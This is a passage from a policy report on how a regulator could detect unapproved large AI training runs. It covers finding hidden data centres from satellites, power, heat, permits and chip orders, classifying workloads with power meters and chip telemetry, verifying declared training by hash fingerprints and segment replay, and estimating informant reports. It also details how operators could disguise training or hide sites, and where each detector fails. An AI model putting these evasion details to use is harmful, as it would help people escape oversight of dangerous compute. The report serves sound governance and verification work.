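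Scher and Thiergart equate 6 MW with about 5,500 American homes, so the larger run would use as much electricity as 41,000 homes and the smaller as much as 4,100. Neither load is unusual for a large site, since a large aluminium smelter draws several hundred megawatts and a big hospital draws a few. The table compares the two runs with cryptocurrency mines, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists among the likely false leads, and with the two sites described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Google Omaha*. The power figures for those two sites exclude cooling.

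| | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days | 4.5 MW | 3,200 |
| Run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 45 MW | 32,000 |
| Average of 137 US cryptocurrency mines | 75 MW | – |
| Huawei's Horinger site, China | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| Google's Omaha site, Nebraska | 237 MW | 199,000 |

A developer can shrink the footprint by spreading the run of 10^26 FLOP over a full year, which needs only about 8,000 chips and 11 MW. Better chips also reduce the power needed. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, which would cut 45 MW to about 18 MW in two years. Meanwhile, lawful sites keep growing. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest now, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s and could in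 principle perform 10^26 FLOP in two and a half days.

### Buildings and cooling equipment

From above, an AI data centre looks much like a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish it: cooling units with large fans on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that a warehouse of the same size has lorries and loading bays instead.

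Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten metres per pixel, can show land clearing and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images at about 30 centimetres per pixel. The Federation of American Scientists puts commercial prices at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, one pass over the nine million square kilometres of land in the United States would cost about $137 million. Governments have their own satellites, but someone still has to examine the images.

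For this reason, most searches start with a tip. After The New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts scanned the county for freshly cleared land. They confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch and much better for following construction at a known address.

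Software may make a wider search practical. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. They acknowledge that their 10 MW detection limit rests on this one analysis, but the economics of cooling support a similar figure. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them on such a small building would be unusual. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

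By this standard, a satellite search could identify the 45 MW site but would probably miss the 4.5 MW one. The year-long run at 11 MW is very close to the limit. Some large sites also lack the usual features. Amazon's standard data centre, for example, has no obvious external fans, though it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

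The regulator also needs a low false-alarm rate, which is the share of lawful activity that a detector flags as a violation. If software wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 100,000 large industrial buildings, inspectors would have 1,000 innocent businesses to visit.

### Heat

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, so a thermal image can show whether a finished building is running. Satellite thermal images used to be too coarse for this. The American satellite Landsat 8 has thermal pixels 100 metres across, each covering five times the area of a 2,000-square-metre building. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish details 3.5 metres across. Foundries, glassworks and large bakeries are hot too, and cloud blocks the view, so thermal images are useful mainly as further evidence about a building that already looks suspicious.

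An operator cannot avoid producing the heat but can dilute it. Teague and colleagues calculated what would happen if a state put 100,000 H100s on the seabed:

temperature rise = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing).

If a site 100 metres wide releases 200 MW of heat into the sea and the heat mixes through 10 metres of depth, a current of only 0.17 metres per second keeps the temperature rise to 0.3°C. The sea surface naturally varies by that much, and most coastal currents are faster. A lake would be a poor hiding place because its water barely moves, and 150 MW would warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4°C.

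### Electricity and water

Power companies have information that satellites can't provide, including each customer's name and address, connection date and hourly electricity use. Most businesses use much less electricity at night, whereas a data centre's demand stays high and nearly flat day and night. A regulator could require utilities to report every new customer above a certain size with this pattern.

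Cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and factories that never shut down all produce the same flat pattern. At 10 MW, the list of candidate sites is still manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size worldwide, which is probably an undercount. A data centre drawing 100 kW, enough for about 100 H100s, is one of millions of mid-sized commercial electricity customers.

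A developer can avoid buying power from a utility by generating its own, but the generators are conspicuous. xAI, which built the first Colossus data centre in Memphis, had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. In April 2025, photographs taken from a hired plane showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and an image from that October shows 12. A government has less conspicuous options, such as naval reactors. Scher and Thiergart note that American naval reactors each produce from tens to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

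Water is a weaker signal. Cooling towers work by evaporating water, which absorbs about 2.4 million joules per kilogram. A 45 MW site that removed all its heat this way would use about 19 litres a second, or 1.6 million litres a day. A desert golf course can use more. The 4.5 MW site would need 160,000 litres a day, which is hard to notice in a town's supply. Air-cooled chillers evaporate almost no water, so an operator can eliminate this signal by accepting a higher electricity bill. OpenAI's very large site in Abilene, Texas, uses air-cooled chillers.

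### Permits and purchases

Building permits are often the most detailed public source. In the United States a data centre normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application can include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. Adding up the generators' capacity gives a rough estimate of the planned power, but Epoch AI warns that the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup than they would need at full load. A firm training in secret could do without backup, since it could resume from a saved copy of the model after a power cut.

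Even an honest permit application helps only if somebody recognises that it is for a data centre, and a shell company can describe its project as a warehouse or a cryptocurrency mine. Many local governments don't publish permits online, and small sites may need little more than the paperwork for an office refit. Permits are most useful when a regulator compares them with other evidence, as with the photographs of the Memphis turbines.

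Suppliers' records can reveal a data centre before there is anything to photograph. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest using them because a data centre contains many specialised parts besides AI chips. Network equipment is the most informative. Teague and colleagues cite a design for 8,192 chips that uses 256 switches to connect the servers and another 36 to connect those switches. At the same ratio, 32,000 chips would need more than 1,100 switches, while 3,200 chips would need little more than 100, which an ordinary cloud company might buy. Transformer orders are weaker evidence of a building's purpose, because factories, wind farms and utilities buy the same models.

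Large orders also tend to leak. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays Bloomberg's reporting on a site of about one gigawatt that could start partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. By September 2026, TechNode (2026) had reported that the order was for at least 160,000 Huawei chips. Insiders revealed both the site and the order more than a year before the chips could be running. However, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had no legal reason to hide the project, and a violator would tell fewer people and split its orders.

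### How Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity

Once analysts have found a building, they can estimate how much computing it could hold. Epoch AI starts with the cooling equipment, because a company has little reason to buy much more than its computers need. From the specifications of hundreds of products, it worked out how much heat a unit removes given its type, its size and its number of fans. Then

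power for computing = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Analysts counted seven cooling towers at one building in Omaha, each with two 5.5-metre fans. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

The next step turns power into chips:

number of chips = power for computing ÷ (power per chip × equipment overhead).

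Analysts usually cannot see which chips are inside a data centre, so they infer the type from what the owner was buying a few months earlier. This works for Google or Microsoft but is much less reliable for a buyer of smuggled chips. An Nvidia B200 draws about 1,000 watts, compared with 700 for an H100, but does 2.5 times the work. Mistaking one for the other therefore changes an estimate of computing power based on the site's power draw by a factor of about 1.75.

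Epoch AI estimates that 80 per cent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Product specifications suggest that its cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, although Epoch has not seen errors that large in the cases it could check. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. Analysts first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

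On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. The rest may not be hidden, since the database leaves out most sites that opened before 2024. Epoch AI also says that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. Both runs in the footprint calculation would fit in sites of that size.

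### Horinger as a test

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how well the method works in a country that discloses little about its AI computing. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) identifies three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern zone has few cooling towers, so the paper concludes that it probably contains no powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, four buildings have enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment.

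Epoch AI then reduced this figure to 170 MW, because local data centres reportedly fill only about 76 per cent of their racks and one building was not yet running. Evidence that the other three were running included what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured ghost images of fan blades, which appear when a fan moves while the satellite is taking the picture. Cottier and Bye used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the buildings contained about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these equal 81,000 H100s, or about 7 per cent of Colossus 2.

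The 90 per cent range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. This wide range may still be narrow enough for a regulator, because the site is large enough to need watching at either end. At 40 per cent efficiency, it could perform 10^26 FLOP in 80 days at the low end and in 21 days at the high end.

Horinger was an easier test than a secret site would be. Officials held a ceremony when land clearing began in October 2023, Huawei's own documents describe servers designed for training large models, and the local government announced the completion of the fourth building. Epoch AI used such disclosures alongside the images. The case shows that outsiders can measure a Chinese data centre they know about, but it is much weaker evidence that they could find one whose owner had kept it secret.

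### What a building cannot tell a regulator

A data centre that trains models looks the same from outside as one that runs them for customers. DeepSeek reportedly intends to use its 160,000 Huawei chips to serve users and has no current plans to train models on them, but satellite images could not confirm this. Outsiders may not even know which developer is using a particular building, because AI developers rent space from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI notes that these arrangements are often secret.

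Outside evidence can set an upper limit on how much computation a site has done. If a site has drawn at most 5 MW since it opened a year ago, it has had enough power for about 3,600 H100s, which could have performed at most 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP at the usual efficiency. A regulator could rule it out as the sole location of a 10^26 FLOP run, but not as one of several small sites sharing the work. The limit would be higher with newer chips. For a larger site, the regulator would have a reason to ask questions or apply for a warrant, but not proof of an offence. To learn what the chips are doing, it would need access to the building or to measurements taken inside it.

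### How long a site could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten, like Teague and colleagues, assess which sites could escape detection at all, but don't estimate how many months a secret site would last before someone found it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner is actively hiding it, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. The 32,000 chips for a 90-day run fall in the middle.

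They also use chip sales to estimate a rough ceiling on the number of untraced chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and further research could probably trace most of the rest, leaving about a million. That is about thirty times what the run requires, so the ceiling is too high to reassure a regulator.

Construction times give a better sense of how long a violator would be exposed. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Horinger took 20 months from land clearing to its first working building. Adding a 90-day run makes 23 months, and for most of that time there are cranes and earthworks to see. Suppose a regulator has a 5 per cent chance of discovering the site each month. Then the chance that it remains hidden throughout is

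0.95^23 ≈ 31 per cent.

Shorter exposure greatly improves the chance of staying hidden, although the 5 per cent is only an illustration. A developer that uses an existing building avoids most of the construction. Epoch AI allows three months to fit out a finished data centre with servers. Three more months for training brings the total to six, and the chance of staying hidden rises to 74 per cent. xAI openly converted a former appliance factory in Memphis to house Colossus. Such a conversion still needs new power and cooling, because AI servers tend to draw more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average.

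Teague and colleagues think a government could most easily disguise a data centre as an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract little attention and technicians can reach the machines. A data centre in a mine or an excavated cavern would be harder to build but also easy to maintain. They rate the seabed the least likely site. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the heavy power cables, and monitors can track these ships. Maintenance is a bigger problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate, faults would interrupt work on 32,000 chips about every hour and a half, and many of those faults would be inside a steel hull.

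Anyone can easily hide a small enough computing cluster. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models with fewer than eight H100-equivalents each. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of this size. An approval regime can tolerate small experiments, but their results reduce the computation needed for a later, larger run.

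A private firm under a domestic regulator would find it harder to hide a data centre than a government would. It cannot close the airspace over the site or power it with a naval reactor, and its builders, power company and planning office all have to answer official questions. If utilities had to report every unexplained load above 10 MW, a small team of inspectors could probably visit every site. But a firm that already owns a large data centre can run the unapproved training there, among its ordinary work.

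## Telling training from other work in a known data centre

When a firm declares a data centre, the regulator learns where the chips are but not what they are used for. A firm with the 32,000 H100s needed for a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP could carry out the run and report that the chips had been serving users.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates two checks on a known site. The regulator has to confirm that declared work is what the firm says it is, and that the chips did no other work. To confirm declared training, it can examine the firm's records and repeat parts of the computation. To look for undeclared work, it can use workload classification, which means inferring from outside signals whether chips are training a model, serving users or doing something else.

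### The rhythm of a training run

In each step of training, every chip works through its share of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change, which takes a lot of power. The chips then exchange their results, and power use falls until the next step begins. In large runs this cycle repeats about once a second. In published measurements, the high-power phase lasts for 55 to 80 per cent of each step, and power then drops by about 30 per cent.

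All the chips in a run do this together, so their swings add up. At 700 watts each, 32,000 H100s draw about 22 MW, so a 30 per cent drop briefly cuts the site's load by nearly 7 MW. Grid operators already treat these swings as an engineering problem.

Chips serving users do not fluctuate in step like this, because requests arrive at irregular times and the software continually adds them to and removes them from each chip's queue. Independent fluctuations partly cancel out, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of chips. If 32,000 chips fluctuated independently instead of in step, the combined swing would be about 180 times smaller.

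### A meter on the building's power supply

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a regulator could detect this rhythm with a single meter on a facility's power supply. They used simulated power data because data-centre operators keep facility-scale measurements private. They simulated training with a model that other researchers had built to study grid stability. In the simulated data centre, one large training run used nine-tenths of the computing power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The comparison case had serving in place of the large run and was otherwise the same.

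The rhythm drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip, and an overheating processor or a congested network link can slow the whole run for minutes or hours. A test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency then loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a Viterbi tracker, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes.

The tracker takes five minutes of readings and cuts them into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, compared with the median for that frame. It then searches for the path from frame to frame that collects the most signal, and deducts a point for every step up or down in frequency:

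score = (signal collected along the path − frequency steps taken) ÷ number of frames.

A training run produces a strong line that drifts slowly in frequency, so a path can follow it and lose few points. During serving, the strongest frequency jumps at random, and a path that follows it loses too many points. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that only 1 per cent of simulated recordings without the large run would trigger it.

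At that false-alarm rate, the tracker detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, even when the rhythm drifted a great deal. With moderate drift, it detected all of them. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98 per cent of runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 59 per cent when it drifted slightly and 23 per cent when it drifted more.

A fairly simple meter is enough, but it has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. Averaging over a full second was just as damaging, because it smooths out a one-second cycle. The hourly readings that help a power company find an unknown data centre are therefore too infrequent for this purpose, and the regulator would have to install its own meter. It would also have to place the meter carefully, since power equipment between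 the chips and the meter can weaken the signal.

A firm that knows about the meter can try to disguise its training. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of disguise at various strengths, 46 combinations in all, and in 43 of them the tracker still detected at least 95 per cent of five-minute recordings. The most effective disguise they found hid 73 per cent of recordings. It didn't slow the chips down, but the model learned less from the same computation. In an experiment with a small language model, disguised training needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result, and better tuning reduced the penalty only to 81 per cent. At 93 per cent, a 90-day run would take 174 days on the same chips, giving informants and inspectors nearly twice as long to notice it. The model had only 30 million parameters, though, so the penalty for a frontier model could be quite different.

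### Why one alarm is not enough

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but a day contains 288 five-minute periods:

288 × 0.01 ≈ 2.9 false alarms a day.

If each of 288 daily checks had a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, an innocent data centre would have only about a 6 per cent chance of getting through a day without an alarm (0.99^288). A regulator watching 100 such sites would receive 288 false alarms a day, or about 105,000 a year, and could investigate only a handful.

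A training run lasts for weeks, however, so the regulator can wait and combine the evidence. Kimpson and colleagues gave each five-minute period a weight based on how unusual its score was:

weight = 1 ÷ (2 × √p),

where p is the share of innocent periods that score at least as high. They multiplied the weights together as the day went on and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. A period with a typical score (p = 0.5) has a weight of about 0.7, so it reduces the total. One with a score that only 1 per cent of innocent periods reach has a weight of 5, and five of those in a row are enough for an alarm. So are two periods that both score higher than all 5,000 innocent ones used for comparison.

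The formula makes the average weight of an innocent period no more than 1. If the periods are independent, an innocent site's product then has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000, however long the regulator watches. In 2,000 simulated days without the large run there were three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit. If the regulator restarted the test every day at 100 sites, it could expect about 37 false alarms a year instead of 105,000, and 37 is a workable number of visits.

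Pooling also exposes most disguised runs. Against the most effective disguise, the test caught 44 per cent of runs within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day. For nearly all of the remaining 13 per cent, the evidence did not build up over time, so this test would never have caught them.

These figures depend on the simulation, and the researchers built its serving half from published descriptions of such systems without checking it against measured power data. False alarms at a real site might also come in clusters, because one unusual but lawful job can run for days, and pooling would then count the same job repeatedly as evidence of training. Before relying on the test, a regulator would need recordings from each site, made when it knew no large training run was under way.

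Other machines and programs can also trigger the meter, because it detects a repeating schedule rather than training itself. Serving can become rhythmic when a firm runs a large batch of evaluations or sets servers aside for processing long prompts. On a single Nvidia A100, an older chip, the researchers found that power management produced its own cycle of about two to three seconds. They suggest keeping a list of known rhythms for each site, as gravitational-wave observatories do for their instruments, but a regulator would need access to the site to compile one.

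### Sensors on the chip

Measuring closer to the chip gives a much more detailed signal. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models in training and in use, and of 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier sorted the recordings into model training, model use and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models absent from its training data. The clearest sign of training was the parameter update at the end of each step, which never happens when a model only answers questions.

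They then recorded four kinds of disguised training and tested a classifier on each kind after it had learned from the other three. It detected three of the kinds at least 99 per cent of the time and the fourth 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule for detecting the parameter update raised the rate for the fourth kind to at least 98 per cent. Disguise slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent in the four models for which they list the slowdown.

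In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic, sampled once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Over five rounds, they then invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to recognise them. The hardest disguises were designed with knowledge of how an earlier version of the classifier worked. Detection of these fell to between 43 and 87 per cent when the new version had not been trained on the particular disguise.

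Two of their results are encouraging for a regulator interested only in very large runs. Disguises that spread the work over several chips were easier to detect than those on a single chip, with detection rates of at least 99.6 per cent, because the traffic between chips gave the classifier more information. The extra energy that training uses is also hard to avoid. Training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as reading it, because training also adjusts the parameters.

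False alarms are a bigger problem at this level than accuracy figures suggest. Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work as training. If it judged every half-minute separately, that would be 88 false flags per chip per day, or 2.8 million a day across 32,000 chips. Waiting for more evidence from the same chip may not help, because a lawful program that resembles training once will probably resemble it every time. It would be better to look for thousands of connected chips that all appear to be training at once, since a frontier run requires this and lawful programs mistaken for training seldom produce it.

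### What each device asks the regulator to trust

The methods differ most in who could falsify the measurement. Software on the firm's own machines reads the telemetry, and a dishonest operator could change the numbers before they reach the regulator. To prevent this, Rahman and Tajdari call for counters that the operator cannot alter, a signed channel to the regulator, and a guarantee that the monitoring software is the approved version. All three would have to be built into the chips or their firmware. Telemetry is more dependable when a cloud provider uses it to check a customer, since the customer doesn't control the underlying machine. The provider could then report training separately from other use, instead of treating all chip-hours alike.

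| Study | Where the device measures | What the regulator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | The power supply of a whole facility | Its own sealed meter, and earlier recordings of the site without a large run |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | The power cables of each chip | Its own probe, and staff with regular access to the building |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Inside each chip | The chip's counters, the software that reads them and the channel that carries the readings |

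The regulator owns the probe, so the operator can fool it only by changing what the chip does. But the probe requires physical access, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that inspectors would probably have to monitor continuously on site. Nobody has tried probes on thousands of chips. A facility meter needs far less equipment, but at the end of 2026 the evidence for it was weaker than the evidence for probes and telemetry, which had been tested on real hardware.

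In April 2026 Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use, and warned that regulators needed one before basing decisions on such detection. The facility study provided a first estimate six months later.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

All three classifiers have to recognise training. A regulator could instead check whether a chip is doing what its owner declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by one H200 while it served a small language model or stood idle, which were the permitted activities. A detector fitted to those recordings, without any examples of training, flagged anything that looked different.

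The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows containing training, including training disguised in five ways. When monitoring the chip continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That last figure is weak evidence, because the chip was idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours and served users for only about 28 minutes. No false alarms occurred in those 28 minutes, but that is too short a test to rule out a true rate of six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 87,000 a day across 32,000 chips.

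The method also relies on the original recordings being trustworthy. If an inspector forgets to record one kind of permitted work, the detector raises alarms almost constantly while that work runs, so the mistake is obvious. But if the recordings include training, the detector can later miss hidden training. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recording, spread it over several days and afterwards run known training on the chip to check that the alarm still works.

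An alarm from this detector means only that the chip did something undeclared. Scientific computing triggers it as reliably as training does. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors must ask about but which does not establish a violation. The approach suits a site with a short list of permitted tasks. A commercial cloud runs thousands of programs that its owner has never seen, and the study did not test the method under those conditions.

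### Checking training that the firm has declared

The largest developers lawfully train models at their sites most of the time, so detecting training there does not help the regulator. The regulator needs to know which model the chips are training and how much computation it has taken. These facts are also in dispute when a firm understates the size of a run.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed the first detailed scheme for checking them. It has three parts:

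1. At random moments, each chip saves a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. The fingerprint is a hash, a short code computed from the data that changes completely if the data change.
2. The firm keeps a transcript of every run, with its settings, the training data in order and copies of the model saved along the way.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read their fingerprints and require the firm to produce the transcript that accounts for each one.

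Inspectors need to examine surprisingly few chips. Take a firm with 100,000 H100s and a violation that amounts to 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, which would occupy about 4,000 of them for a year at full speed. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, one that took part has a 95 per cent chance of holding evidence from any given month. A chip picked at random then has a 4 per cent chance of having taken part and a 3.8 per cent chance of holding evidence. With 60 chips inspected over the year,

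chance of catching the run = 1 − (1 − 0.038)^60 ≈ 90 per cent.

A violation of about 10^25 FLOP would occupy far fewer chips, so inspectors would have to examine about 770 a year for the same chance.

The transcript might be false, so the regulator has to test it. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so Shavit proposes repeating randomly chosen segments, a method adapted from earlier work on proving who trained a model. The regulator loads one saved copy of the model, trains it on the listed data for a set number of steps and compares the result with the next saved copy. Rounding errors accumulate differently on different machines, so the test allows a small difference between the two.

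How much the regulator learns from this depends on how much of the transcript is false:

chance of finding a false segment = 1 − (1 − share of segments that are false)^(number checked).

If 5 per cent of the segments are false, checking 60 segments has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false one. If only one in a thousand is false, the chance is 6 per cent. In a run of 10,000 segments, checking 60 means repeating just 0.6 per cent of the run. The method therefore takes little computation and is good at exposing a largely invented transcript, but it could easily miss a small alteration.

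Some simple rules would make false accounts harder to construct. Shavit suggests that firms start every run from random parameters that the regulator can verify, so they cannot present one long run as several short ones. Firms could also file hashes of their settings and data before training begins. But researchers have since fooled the original method for repeating segments, and Shavit left a provably secure version as an open problem. The regulator could make cheating riskier by keeping some of its tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

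### Progress since 2023

Later work has made the idea more practical without solving the security problem. *SciCheck* (2026) reduces the storage needed, which matters because a single saved copy of a frontier model can take up terabytes. At the end of each pass through the data, the trainer publishes a hash of the saved copies. A public source of random numbers then determines which segments of the training the checker will repeat, so nobody can prepare those segments in advance. The trainer keeps the saved copies for those segments and deletes the rest.

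*OVIG* (2026) addresses the mismatch between machines. Forcing a run to be exactly repeatable can slow it down or require software changes, so *OVIG* compares the calculated adjustments to the parameters and accepts differences up to a limit found by experiment. It also assesses the main alternatives. Cryptographic proofs of training would remove the need to repeat the work, but they still take too much computation for routine use on large models. Secure hardware that certifies its own computations has known weaknesses.

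None of this is a tested inspection system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* listed basic tasks as unsolved in 2025, including how to detect code and data designed to pass a check that repeats only part of the work. A domestic regulator has an advantage over inspectors checking a foreign state because it can fine or prosecute a firm for keeping false records and question the engineers who kept them.

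### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

A perfect transcript proves that the declared run took place. It leaves open whether the chips did something else as well. The regulator would like to close that gap by adding up the energy:

energy measured = energy for declared work + energy for hidden work + overhead.

Even if a regulator knew the declared work and the overhead, it couldn't reliably work out how much energy was left for hidden work, because the energy used per operation isn't fixed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that it varied by a factor of 25 on an A100, depending on the kind of arithmetic. An energy total that looks right for the declared work may therefore also be consistent with declared work that used less energy than expected and hidden work that used the rest.

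The researchers expressed the uncertainty as a share of the chip's full capacity. With only a power meter and knowledge of the declared work's number format, the regulator could not rule out hidden computation equal to 1.16 times that capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster kind of arithmetic. It is a worst case that may be physically unattainable, but in a test the researchers hid computation equal to 0.41 times the chip's capacity without changing the energy total.

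If the regulator repeats the declared work on its own chips, it can see how much energy that work should have taken, and the bound falls to 0.34. With further assumptions about what kind of work a violator would hide and how much power an occupied chip draws, the bound falls to 0.059. If that figure held for 32,000 H100s over 90 days, a violator could hide up to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the European Union's threshold but well below 10^26.

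The lower bounds depend on the regulator knowing the clock speed at which the chips ran, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method for observing it reliably is ready for use. If the clock speed is unknown, repeating the work leaves the bound at about 1, hardly better than the meter alone. Their measurements also cover only single chips, and they do not offer a bound for a whole data centre.

### Protecting trade secrets

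Repeating a segment of training requires the model's parameters, training data and settings. These are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so a firm would reasonably object to copying them onto a government computer. Shavit proposed a small "trusted cluster" that both sides have inspected and that has no connection to the outside world. The firm first gives the regulator only hashes of its transcript. It later loads the real files into the cluster, which checks them against the hashes, repeats the chosen segments and reports whether they passed, without ever showing the regulator the files.

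*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar check for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a proprietary model. The check repeats the computation inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor that is meant to be unreadable to the machine's owner. The system divides the work into blocks that separate enclaves can check at the same time. This method doesn't require a dedicated cluster, but it relies on the kind of secure hardware that *OVIG* describes as incomplete protection.

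Power measurements reveal much less, but they still carry some risk. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure of neural networks and even to reconstruct users' text. A regulator can reduce this risk by recording less. In Gargiulo and Kulp's data, cutting the probe's sampling rate by a factor of 256 lowered accuracy only from about 97 to 95 per cent. A facility meter that takes two readings a second records even less, and a competitor could learn little from it beyond when a large run starts and stops.

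## Informants, audits and inspections

A power meter can show that a site is training a large model, but an employee can tell the regulator which model it is, who ordered the run and whether that person knew it needed approval.

Many people have to know something about a large training run. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models lists more than 500 authors, and other staff bought the chips, wired the buildings and approved the payments. Suppliers, landlords and lenders see parts of the project from outside. Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that a developer who hides a run by spreading it over hundreds of small sites increases its risk of exposure, because each site needs people to install and maintain the machines. A developer using a single secure building can manage with a much smaller team.

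### The chance that somebody talks

If n insiders know about an illegal run, and each independently has a probability q of reporting it, then

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

With 300 insiders and a q of 1 per cent, the chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. A violator can lower this chance by telling fewer people that the run lacks approval. If only 30 of the 300 know, the chance falls to 26 per cent.

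The result depends heavily on q, which nobody has measured for AI developers. In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes used three secrets that had come out, including the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, to estimate a rate of about four leaks per million insiders per year. At that rate, 300 people would almost certainly keep a year-long project secret. But Grimes chose assumptions that favoured the conspirators, and no programme was paying those insiders to talk.

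It is also doubtful that insiders decide independently whether to report. Colleagues share managers, lawyers and a financial interest in the company, so they may all keep quiet for the same reasons. Suppose that in half of firms each insider has a 2 per cent chance of reporting, and in the other half nobody would report. The average is still 1 per cent, but the chance of a report from 300 insiders is only about 50 per cent, and adding more insiders hardly raises it. Once one person has talked, however, they can name colleagues who may cooperate with the regulator to protect themselves.

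The number of insiders may also shrink. Scher expects AI systems to do a growing share of AI research, perhaps all of it. If 20 engineers directing AI agents could do the work of 300, the same 1 per cent chance of each person reporting would give only an 18 per cent chance of any report.

### Legal protection for informants

Four laws and bills bear on whether an insider at an AI developer can safely report a violation. Only one of them offers money.

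| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | What an insider can report | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | None |
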